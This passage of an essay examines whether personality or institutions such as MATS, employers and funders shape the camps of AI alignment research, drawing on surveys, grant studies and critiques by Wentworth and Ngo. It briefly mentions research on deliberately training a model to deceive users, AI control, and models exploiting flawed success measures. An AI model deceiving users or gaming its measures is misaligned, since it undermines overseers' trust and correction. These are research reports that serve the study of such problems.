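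Comparing people who use similar methods helps with some of these problems, but if traits lead people to choose certain methods, the comparison removes part of the effect that researchers want to measure. Researchers can't assign personalities at random, but they could measure students' traits before the students choose a lab and follow them for years.

Sulik and colleagues expect similar patterns in other fields but acknowledge that this still has to be shown. Studies of philosophers, whose work is closer to agent foundations than most psychology is, give mixed results. In *The psychology of philosophy*, Yaden and Anderson surveyed 314 professional philosophers on 30 central questions in their field and found little or no evidence that personality predicts philosophical views, although some other psychological traits did predict them. *Great Minds do not Think Alike* (2023) tested whether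 people who do well on tests of reflective thinking hold different philosophical views, using 1,299 laypeople and philosophers. Most of the correlations disappeared after controls for factors such as numeracy and a preference for open-minded thinking. A few survived, including a link between reflective thinking and the belief that science reveals the fundamental nature of the world, which is at least close to a view about what research can achieve.

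### AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers

The closest data on alignment comes from AE Studio, a company that also works on neglected approaches to alignment. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 people. The company recruited nearly all of them by posting on LessWrong. Its invitation, *Survey for alignment researchers!*, offered to donate $40 to an AI safety organization for each researcher who took part. When someone asked who counted as an alignment researcher, the company encouraged anyone associated with alignment to respond.

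One reader of AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* gave up on the survey because it was too long, and suspected that the people who finished it were mostly junior. AE Studio partly answered this criticism by replying that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. But none of the respondents who named their employer listed MIRI or Google DeepMind, so the sample may lack some of the best-known researchers in agent foundations and interpretability. The survey was also for technical researchers, so it provides little evidence about the governance camp.

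The questionnaire measured the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). It also measured three moral values (tradition, compassion and liberty), risk-taking, self-control, concern for others and how much people discount future rewards. On average, alignment researchers were more neurotic, open, conscientious and extraverted than the general population. This may help explain who enters the field, but it doesn't show whether the camps differ from each other.

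Respondents also rated how promising they found different research directions. They rated evaluations and interpretability highest, followed by work on controlling AI systems (such as preventing deception or editing models), then plans to have AI solve alignment, and finally theory. They predicted this ranking accurately when asked what the community as a whole would think.

Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluations and interpretability are popular because they offer quick, measurable and prestigious progress. They also say the neglected approaches AE Studio favors would probably count as theory, so they have a stake in how people read this result. Whatever its cause, the ranking reflects the group's average opinion, so it would look the same whether personality explained all of the disagreement within the group or none of it.

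### Predicting research views from personality

Berg and colleagues tested the link to personality by training a random forest, which combines the results of many simple decision trees, to predict people's views on alignment questions from their scores on the personality and moral scales. Its predictions were significantly better than chance.

Predictions can be better than chance and still be poor. Suppose random guessing would be right 20% of the time. A program that was right 30% of the time could do clearly better than guessing if tested on enough people, but it would still be wrong about 70% of them.

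The program's most useful predictor of support for a pause in AI development was how much a person valued liberty. But some questions on the liberty scale are about government control, so this may only show that people's political opinions are consistent. The best predictor of enthusiasm for controlling AI systems was a person's own self-control. Berg and colleagues find this intriguing, but it could be a coincidence, since a program that chooses among many scales for many questions will sometimes pick an odd one.

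The most specific result is that people who discounted the future more were somewhat keener on theory. The survey asked people to choose between smaller sums of money soon and larger sums later, and used their answers to estimate a discount rate, *k*. In the usual formula, a reward of *A* after a delay of *D* days is worth *A*/(1 + *kD*) now. For someone with a *k* of 0.01, $100 in 100 days is worth only $50 today. The correlation between *k* and support for theory was 0.19 (*p* = 0.03).

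A correlation of 0.19 means that discounting accounts for less than 4% of the variation in support for theory. With about 125 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.35, so the true correlation could be close to zero. More than 70% of alignment researchers had extremely low discount rates, so the result may depend heavily on the minority who didn't.

The number of possible tests is a bigger problem. A *p*-value of 0.03 means that if discounting and support for theory were unrelated, a correlation this strong would turn up about 3% of the time. But if no real effects exist, a researcher who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of at least one false positive. AE Studio's survey had 12 main scales and four broad groups of research directions, which makes 48 possible correlations. On average, two or three of those would pass the 5% threshold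 by chance. A standard correction for just 20 tests would require a *p*-value below 0.0025, far lower than the 0.03 found here.

The direction of the effect is also hard to interpret. Berg and colleagues suggest that people who care less about the future feel less urgency and so are more patient with impractical work. But if the correlation had been negative, someone could just as easily have said that patient people prefer research that takes decades. Since either result could have been explained, the explanation adds little support. Berg and colleagues do call the project exploratory and ask others to replicate it.

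### Has anyone checked the results?

Checking this would be fairly easy, because the repository *alignment survey dashboard* contains the anonymized answers and the analysis code, and AE Studio built an online tool for exploring the answers. But nobody seems to have published a full reanalysis or repeated the survey with a new group of alignment researchers. Berg and colleagues left space in their post for other people's discoveries, and it is still empty.

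In one small check, a reader used the tool to compare respondents who had published a paper with those who hadn't. About 55% of the published respondents supported a pause in AI development, compared with about 75% of the unpublished ones. The personality results looked similar in both groups. So some of the survey's findings depend on who counts as an alignment researcher, though the findings about personality may not.

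The ranking of research directions has better support from other sources. A commenter from MATS, a program that trains new alignment researchers, told AE Studio that the program's 2024 applicants and mentors had similar priorities. *Expert Survey* later asked 53 experts to rate the importance and tractability of 105 research areas. Several of the areas rated most promising involved monitoring AI systems and testing them for dangerous abilities. Neither finding is evidence about whether personality explains the preferences.

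The MATS commenter also had data on 719 applicants, whom alignment employers had had little chance to influence. Mechanistic interpretability attracted men most disproportionately, and governance attracted women. So some differences between the camps exist before people get jobs in the field. But the commenter thinks the cause may be what people studied, since men are overrepresented in physics and software engineering and women in the humanities.

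A larger survey covers effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and has many members who work on AI risk. In *EA survey personality traits in the EA community*, Sleegers and Moss analyzed 1,602 people's answers from 2018. After controlling for age and sex, they found that none of the Big Five personality traits predicted support for causes aimed at the long-term future, including reducing risks from AI. People who often imagined other people's points of view were slightly less likely to favor long-term causes. Moss considers it important that these links were weak, because some people had expected large effects.

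### How stable the traits are

Only lasting dispositions can keep the camps apart. Berg and colleagues chose the Big Five partly because people's scores stay fairly consistent over their lives. The evidence that tolerance of ambiguity is stable is weaker. Sulik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.63 between people's scores on the same test taken six months apart.

Some of that change is measurement error. Comparing two halves of the questionnaire gave a reliability of 0.86, and dividing 0.63 by 0.86 gives a rough estimate of the trait's own stability, about 0.73. So people mostly kept their place relative to others, but some seem to have really changed within half a year. This isn't enough to predict stability over a 30-year career. Sulik and colleagues also warn that a trait with high reliability can still change over a lifetime or depend on the situation. The psychologists surveyed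 were split on whether personality is stable, which was one of the 16 disputed themes.

Traits might not need to last for decades to explain today's camps, because alignment is a young field. Most respondents to AE Studio's survey were under 30, and only about 40% had been involved for two years or more. A preference that lasted from the end of a degree to a second job could be enough to put someone in a camp, but it couldn't show that the camps would survive a prolonged change in jobs and grants.

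### Traits and epistemic values

Even a permanent trait is different from an epistemic value. A researcher can offer "this result is rigorous" to a colleague as a reason, whereas a dislike of loose ends only describes the person who has it. A researcher who hates loose ends may still agree that an untidy experiment is the best use of the next grant.

The psychology survey by Sulik and colleagues tested whether a trait and a belief much closer to an epistemic value predict a psychologist's use of mathematical or computational models. Scoring one standard deviation higher on the trait, imagining and rotating shapes, raised the odds of using these models by about 34%. Believing one standard deviation more strongly in the importance of mathematical models raised them by about 89%. Using models may well strengthen that belief, so the second figure doesn't prove that values drive the choice. But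 the trait and the belief each predicted the choice separately, so measuring one doesn't replace measuring the other.

The same trait can also lead people to opposite choices. Someone with little tolerance for ambiguity might avoid agent foundations because many of its problems have no agreed formulation and may have no solution. Or they might be drawn to it because it aims to replace vague ideas with exact definitions. We couldn't predict their choice from their score unless we also knew whether they thought those definitions were achievable.

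## Evidence that training, employers and funding produce the differences

A researcher's sense of what is achievable comes partly from other people. Mentors show newcomers which problems people manage to finish, employers decide which projects get staff and computing power, and funders decide which groups can grow. These influences could produce separate camps even if researchers entered the field with no strong preferences.

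### Selection and socialization

A group can come to share values through selection, by admitting people who already hold them or losing people who don't. It can also happen through socialization, where people's values change after they join.

A survey of current researchers' preferences can't distinguish between people changing their minds and people leaving. Suppose a company hires 100 researchers, of whom 60 prefer experiments and 40 prefer theory, and three years later 80% of those still there prefer experiments. 20 theorists could have changed their minds, making 80 experimenters out of 100, or 25 theorists could have quit without anyone changing their mind, leaving 60 experimenters out of 75.

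Distinguishing selection from socialization would require tracking people's views from before they join a group. If selection explains the differences, newcomers should already differ from the rest of the field when they arrive, and people who leave should keep their views. If socialization does, views should shift with time in the group, and similar people who join different groups should come to hold different views. No study of this kind seems to exist for alignment researchers, so the available evidence is indirect.

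Institutions can also change what people do without changing what they value. A theorist who can only get paid to run experiments may run them for years and still think a theorem would be worth more.

### Training at MATS

Many new researchers enter the field through MATS, which places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. For the 12-week program in summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow housing, a research manager, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. The mentors came from AI companies, the UK AI Security Institute, and research groups such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research.

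Longterm Wiki's *MATS Summer 2026 Program* lists research streams in empirical alignment, interpretability, policy and strategy, technical governance and compute infrastructure. It names ARC, the theory organization Paul Christiano founded, as one of the mentors' employers. So fellows have some choice between camps, but they can only join a project that a mentor wants to supervise. The program's computing budget is much more useful to someone who trains models than to someone who proves theorems.

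Until 2026, each MATS stream reviewed its own applicants, and mentors who choose their own fellows will probably favor people who already think as they do. The summer 2026 cohort was the first with a central review, which could help separate this selection effect from mentors' influence on their fellows' views. If selection made the fellows in a stream resemble one another, they should now start out less alike. If mentors also change their fellows' views, the fellows should still become more alike over the 12 weeks. MATS could check this by asking them the same questions at the beginning and the end.

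According to MATS, about 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and around 10% have co-founded AI safety startups. These figures don't measure how much the training changed anyone, since most applicants presumably wanted such a job already. A better test would compare alumni with applicants who narrowly missed a place. If, hypothetically, 70% of those applicants also ended up in the field, the program would have raised the share by about 10 percentage points. A separate survey in 2025 asked alumni what they thought the program had done for them, but MATS warns that the 123 respondents were mostly engaged and successful, and that their answers are subjective.

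Training programs can also affect the camps by creating employers. One respondent to a 2024 MATS survey wrote that Apollo Research would not exist without the program. Apollo now runs experiments with OpenAI and supplies mentors for new fellows. A program that starts with slightly more experimenters than theorists could widen the gap this way without changing anyone's views.

Employers' preferences matter too. For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), MATS staff interviewed 31 people in the field and described several types of researcher. "Connectors" turn abstract ideas into new lines of experiment, "iterators" are strong experimenters who learn quickly from results, and "amplifiers" manage and communicate research well. Iterators were widely in demand. A student who knows this has a good reason to learn to run experiments, even if other work interests them more.

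Newcomers may also copy a camp's work without adopting its reasons. A commenter on Ngo's *What just happened?* says this happened with AI control. According to the commenter, Redwood Research had strategic reasons for the work that many junior researchers didn't fully understand, and small grants and training programs encouraged them to start building on about the third day. The commenter would have preferred six weeks of reading and two weeks of writing proposals, and suspects that mentors would have agreed if anyone had asked. If this is right, some people work on control because it was the easiest project to start, and their work is weak evidence of their values.

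### What employers make possible

Some experiments are only possible inside an AI company. Højmark and colleagues, for example, needed unreleased checkpoints of OpenAI's o3. In Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, a 2023 profile of Anthropic, the researcher Evan Hubinger plans to train a version of Claude to deceive its users and then test whether standard training removes the deception. Someone without access to such a model could not run this test. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, warns Hubinger not to assume that the deception will survive.

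The same profile describes Anthropic's belief that leading on safety requires building advanced models as well as writing papers about them. People who strongly rejected that belief were unlikely to apply, so staff could have held it before they joined. Anthropic's seven founders had themselves all left OpenAI.

But an employer doesn't determine a researcher's camp, since researchers at the same company work in very different ways. Arb Research's 2025 review lists separate Anthropic teams for interpretability, control and alignment evaluations. Google DeepMind has an interpretability team and a Causal Incentives Working Group, which studies agents mathematically. Arb Research also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that he rarely gets to assign anyone a project, because researchers "are going to work on what they're going to work on". Executives have reasons to say their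 researchers are free to choose their work, but if Altman is right, OpenAI influences its research mostly through hiring.

Companies have more control over what researchers publish. In a reply to *What just happened?*, Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check, explains why he now publishes less. Some of his work applies obvious techniques to problems specific to Anthropic, and some would reveal details of how the company trains its models. Some also makes models more valuable, so to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who worry about helping competitors. Marks thinks this may be a sign that he is working on the wrong things.

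Another commenter, who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018, recalls that the company guided researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as alarmism. Relaxing that guidance took months of internal argument. Middle managers resisted more than top leadership did, and conditions improved as concern about AI became more respectable. Rules like these can make employees look more united than they are, so DeepMind researchers' public statements at the time were an unreliable guide to their beliefs.

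The nonprofit MIRI, like some companies, kept its research private by default for a time. It feared that publishing would help people build more capable AI. The secrecy made its work harder for outsiders to judge, and probably harder for newcomers to take up.

### Who pays for which work

Most of the AI industry funds iterative alignment, the largest category of alignment research in Arb Research's review. Arb Research estimates that iterative alignment has more than ten times as many staff as unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model and has 10 to 50 full-time staff. Unlearning's funders include the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, the MacArthur Foundation, the British and Canadian AI safety institutes, and some companies. Staff numbers are only a rough guide to spending, because salaries and computing costs vary widely. Companies need iterative alignment to make their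 products usable, so they would have a reason to fund it even if nobody in the field preferred it.

Charities and governments can support work that companies neglect. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked for proposals in 21 areas of technical safety and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. Much of the list covered experiments on language models and research into their internals, but it also included some theory. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project that July with about £15 million and invited work in complexity theory, game theory and learning theory. So major funders were willing to pay for mathematics, though these sums were small compared with what companies spend. A call for proposals shows only what a funder wants, since the final grants depend on who applies.

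Groups that avoid commercially useful work may find it harder to grow. In early 2023, members of the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) in Prague discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their reasoning. They decided not to publish these ideas and worked instead on a theory of agents made up of other agents. Jan Kulveit, who helps run the group, argues in the discussion of *What just happened?* that people get little credit for steps they don't take. Kulveit says the group had trouble keeping people and raising money after that decision, and might have become larger and better known if it had pursued the language model ideas.

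If this happens often, the field will increasingly consist of people from groups that chose fundable work, even if no researcher's values change. One case can't show how often it happens. Kulveit adds that ACS has had more funding since 2026 and is growing reasonably fast.

### How much money changes scientists' work

Economists have measured the effects of funding more carefully in the life sciences. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers studied grants that the US National Institutes of Health set aside for chosen topics. Myers compared each topic with scientists' earlier work and looked at who applied. Scientists strongly preferred topics close to their earlier work, and getting them to change direction even slightly took a substantial amount of expected funding. The targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, however, which may have made up for the extra cost.

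This suggests that a new grant program in alignment would mostly attract people whose work already fits, at least at first. It doesn't show that researchers' values are fixed, because a biologist who changes topic may need new equipment, new collaborators and years of reading, which would make the change hard even without any attachment to the old topic. Moving from one kind of software experiment to another is probably easier for an alignment researcher, although moving from experiments to proofs could be just as hard.

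Funding can also affect how much risk scientists take. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared 73 biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. The institute funded people instead of particular projects, gave them at least five years, and tolerated early failure. NIH grants were usually shorter and required scientists to describe their planned work.

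Azoulay and colleagues weighted the comparison group to resemble the institute's scientists and tracked how each group's output changed. They estimated that the institute's funding raised the number of articles by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The scientists also had more failures, publishing 35% more articles that drew fewer citations than their least-cited article from before the award. Their research topics also became more novel.

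The institute tries to choose these scientists just before they do important work, and it may notice promise that doesn't show up in publication records. It also gives them more money, so tolerance of failure may not explain the whole difference. Still, better selection alone doesn't easily explain the rise in failures, since a funder that was only good at spotting people who will succeed would not obviously choose more people who fail.

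Someone on a 12-week fellowship needs a result before it ends, which is a strong reason to choose a small experiment over an open-ended question, even if they value generality more than anything else. We would learn more about their values by seeing what they chose with five years of secure funding.

### Wentworth: the field rewards easy problems

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks these pressures have led the whole field astray. In *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It* (2024), he compares the field to a drunk who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He argues that most researchers work on problems because they are easy, not because solving them would remove a main obstacle to human survival.

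Newcomers who try a hard problem often don't know how to start, so they switch to one where they can make progress. This would be a kind of socialization. Selection then adds to the effect, because people who choose easier problems have more results to show, and results bring attention, jobs and students. Wentworth's remedy also relies on selection, by recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc, who might be able to work on the hard problems without giving up.

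Some of this fits the evidence from MATS and from grants, but people can also decide, after careful thought, to work on what they are able to study. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews held with 17 experts in 2023 and early 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time. Two of those seven thought people should concentrate on that possibility however likely it was, because they could study such models and couldn't study an unknown alternative. One comparison in the interviews was to watching the truck coming toward you even though heart disease may be more likely to kill you.

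The interviewees often complained that the field relied too much on theoretical argument, did too little independent thinking, and had supported the leading AI companies. The first complaint is nearly the opposite of Wentworth's. However, nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, so the sample lacked the people most likely to defend theory.

Wentworth's explanation would be more convincing if the people who gave up on hard problems still thought those problems mattered most. If they had concluded that the problems were badly posed, or that current models offered a better way to approach them, their beliefs would explain the change at least as well as the rewards do.

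### Ngo: arguments from impact

Ngo's explanation depends more on how people justify their work. In *What just happened?*, he uses "pragmatic alignment" to name a group of people who defended projects by predicting their effects on the world and almost never called out colleagues for misusing such predictions. He argues that ties to AI companies then influenced which predictions people found convincing.

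In the comments, Ngo describes how the meaning of "alignment research" could drift. Some research tackles the hard parts of the problem directly, and Ngo puts Christiano's early theory in this group. A second group is meant to make that research possible, and Ngo's example is Christiano's work on training models with human feedback (RLHF). A third is meant to help the second, and Ngo's example is Dario Amodei's efforts to build larger language models at OpenAI. Each step can sound reasonable while the chance of reaching the goal falls. If each step had a 60% chance of leading to the next, work two steps away would have only a 36% chance of helping.

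Ngo's main example is WebGPT, an OpenAI system that could search the internet. Some colleagues considered it an alignment project because a model that can look things up might be more honest. According to Ngo, it became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose release brought many billions of dollars into AI.

Ngo also criticizes the argument from "overhangs". According to this argument, if computing power keeps getting cheaper but nobody uses it to build advanced AI, progress could be dangerously sudden when someone finally does, so advancing sooner and more gradually might be safer. Ngo says people used this reasoning to justify speeding up whatever they already wanted to work on. A commenter replies that the argument itself still holds. If AI reaches a given level earlier, less computing power is available at that point, so the next steps should take longer. That would give people more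 time to study models that are nearly dangerous, even though the danger would arrive sooner.

Several people Ngo criticizes, or their colleagues, have disputed parts of his account. Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Christiano has also argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without RLHF if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations. Ngo finds this claim suspicious because OpenAI had reported that people preferred a small model trained with RLHF to one more than 100 times larger that had only learned from examples. But the AI evaluator Beth Barnes pointed out that the small model was probably fitted too closely to its raters' tastes. Ngo later agreed that correcting for this could greatly reduce the small model's advantage.

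After readers objected, Ngo also withdrew his criticism that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back an influential paper on how language models improve with size. OpenAI had delayed publishing it for about six months. Ngo also learned that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no stake in OpenAI, had praised a follow-up paper on RLHF for measuring how the method breaks down under pressure. He said this moved him somewhat toward seeing the work as a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

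Marks gives a different explanation for the choices that Ngo attributes to motivated reasoning. He says researchers should try simple methods before complicated ones, because otherwise they can't tell why the complicated one works. For example, if debate between AI systems gave good results, the benefit might come from the human ratings used in training rather than the debate. On this view, Christiano was right to study RLHF first. Marks also thinks that Ngo trusts his own sense of deep progress too much, and that practical applications are a good way to expose illusory results. Ngo replies that asking whether a method works yields far less information than looking closely at something surprising, as Darwin did with birds and beetles.

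Marks accepts that he is following much the same policy as Christiano, and says he should change course if that policy made things worse. He doesn't think Ngo has shown that it did, because Ngo gives little attention to the benefits. Ngo answers that nobody can reliably estimate what would have happened otherwise. That is a fair reason to doubt Christiano's defense, but the same uncertainty makes it equally hard to show that the work did more harm than good.

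Measurements give some support to part of Ngo's case. According to a coauthor, *Safetywashing* found that about half of the safety benchmarks it tested were highly correlated with models' general abilities. A team could therefore report progress on safety when it had mainly made a model more capable. But the correlation is not evidence of motive, since a sincere researcher could easily make the same mistake.

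Ngo's theory about motives is hard to test. One commenter noted that Christiano and his colleague Jacob Hilton had left OpenAI for a small theory organization, which seems surprising if money or prestige motivated them. Ngo replied that people gain less from each extra year at a leading company, so their leaving is only weak evidence against his theory. If both staying and leaving fit the theory, neither is strong evidence for it. Knowing whether people's arguments changed after they accepted a job would be more informative.

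### Employees who disagree with their companies

Employees' doubts about their own companies' models suggest that employers don't fully determine what their researchers believe. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen sources said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that the companies would put profit ahead of safety.

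OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

The report isn't a survey, so "many" could mean a small minority or most of the staff. The sources are unnamed, and people who talk to reporters may be unhappier than their colleagues. Marks, writing under his own name a few months earlier, described Anthropic's leaders as generally reasonable and responsive to good arguments, though he added that they might have fooled him. He also made points that a recruiter would probably leave out, advising people who want to improve the world against joining an AI company just to help it win and warning that its staff might exaggerate the good it does.

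Some of the apparent dissent is also close to company policy. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic joined the July letter in which AI company employees asked the US government to help pace AI development, so Anthropic employees who signed it were not defying their employer. Calling for an end to training, or accusing executives of being out of touch, is much better evidence of independence.

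But dissenters may leave. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) describes experts at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies going public with their concerns, some quitting in protest. Each such departure leaves a staff that agrees with the company a little more, as in the example where 25 theorists quit. Over several years, the effect of these departures could look just like socialization.

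Colleagues can also disagree about the research itself. An OpenAI researcher who commented on *What just happened?* agreed with much of Ngo's account but said it didn't describe their own reasoning. They recalled telling the people involved that the honesty argument for WebGPT was poor, and they instead studied how models exploit flawed measures of success. This is one person's memory of events several years earlier, but it suggests that people at the same company who heard the same arguments could disagree about which work was worthwhile.

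The fears that Mills describes are mostly about what companies should release or build, which is a different question from how to do research. An employee could want OpenAI to stop training new models and still believe, perhaps because of years spent working there, that experiments on existing models are the best way to learn about alignment.
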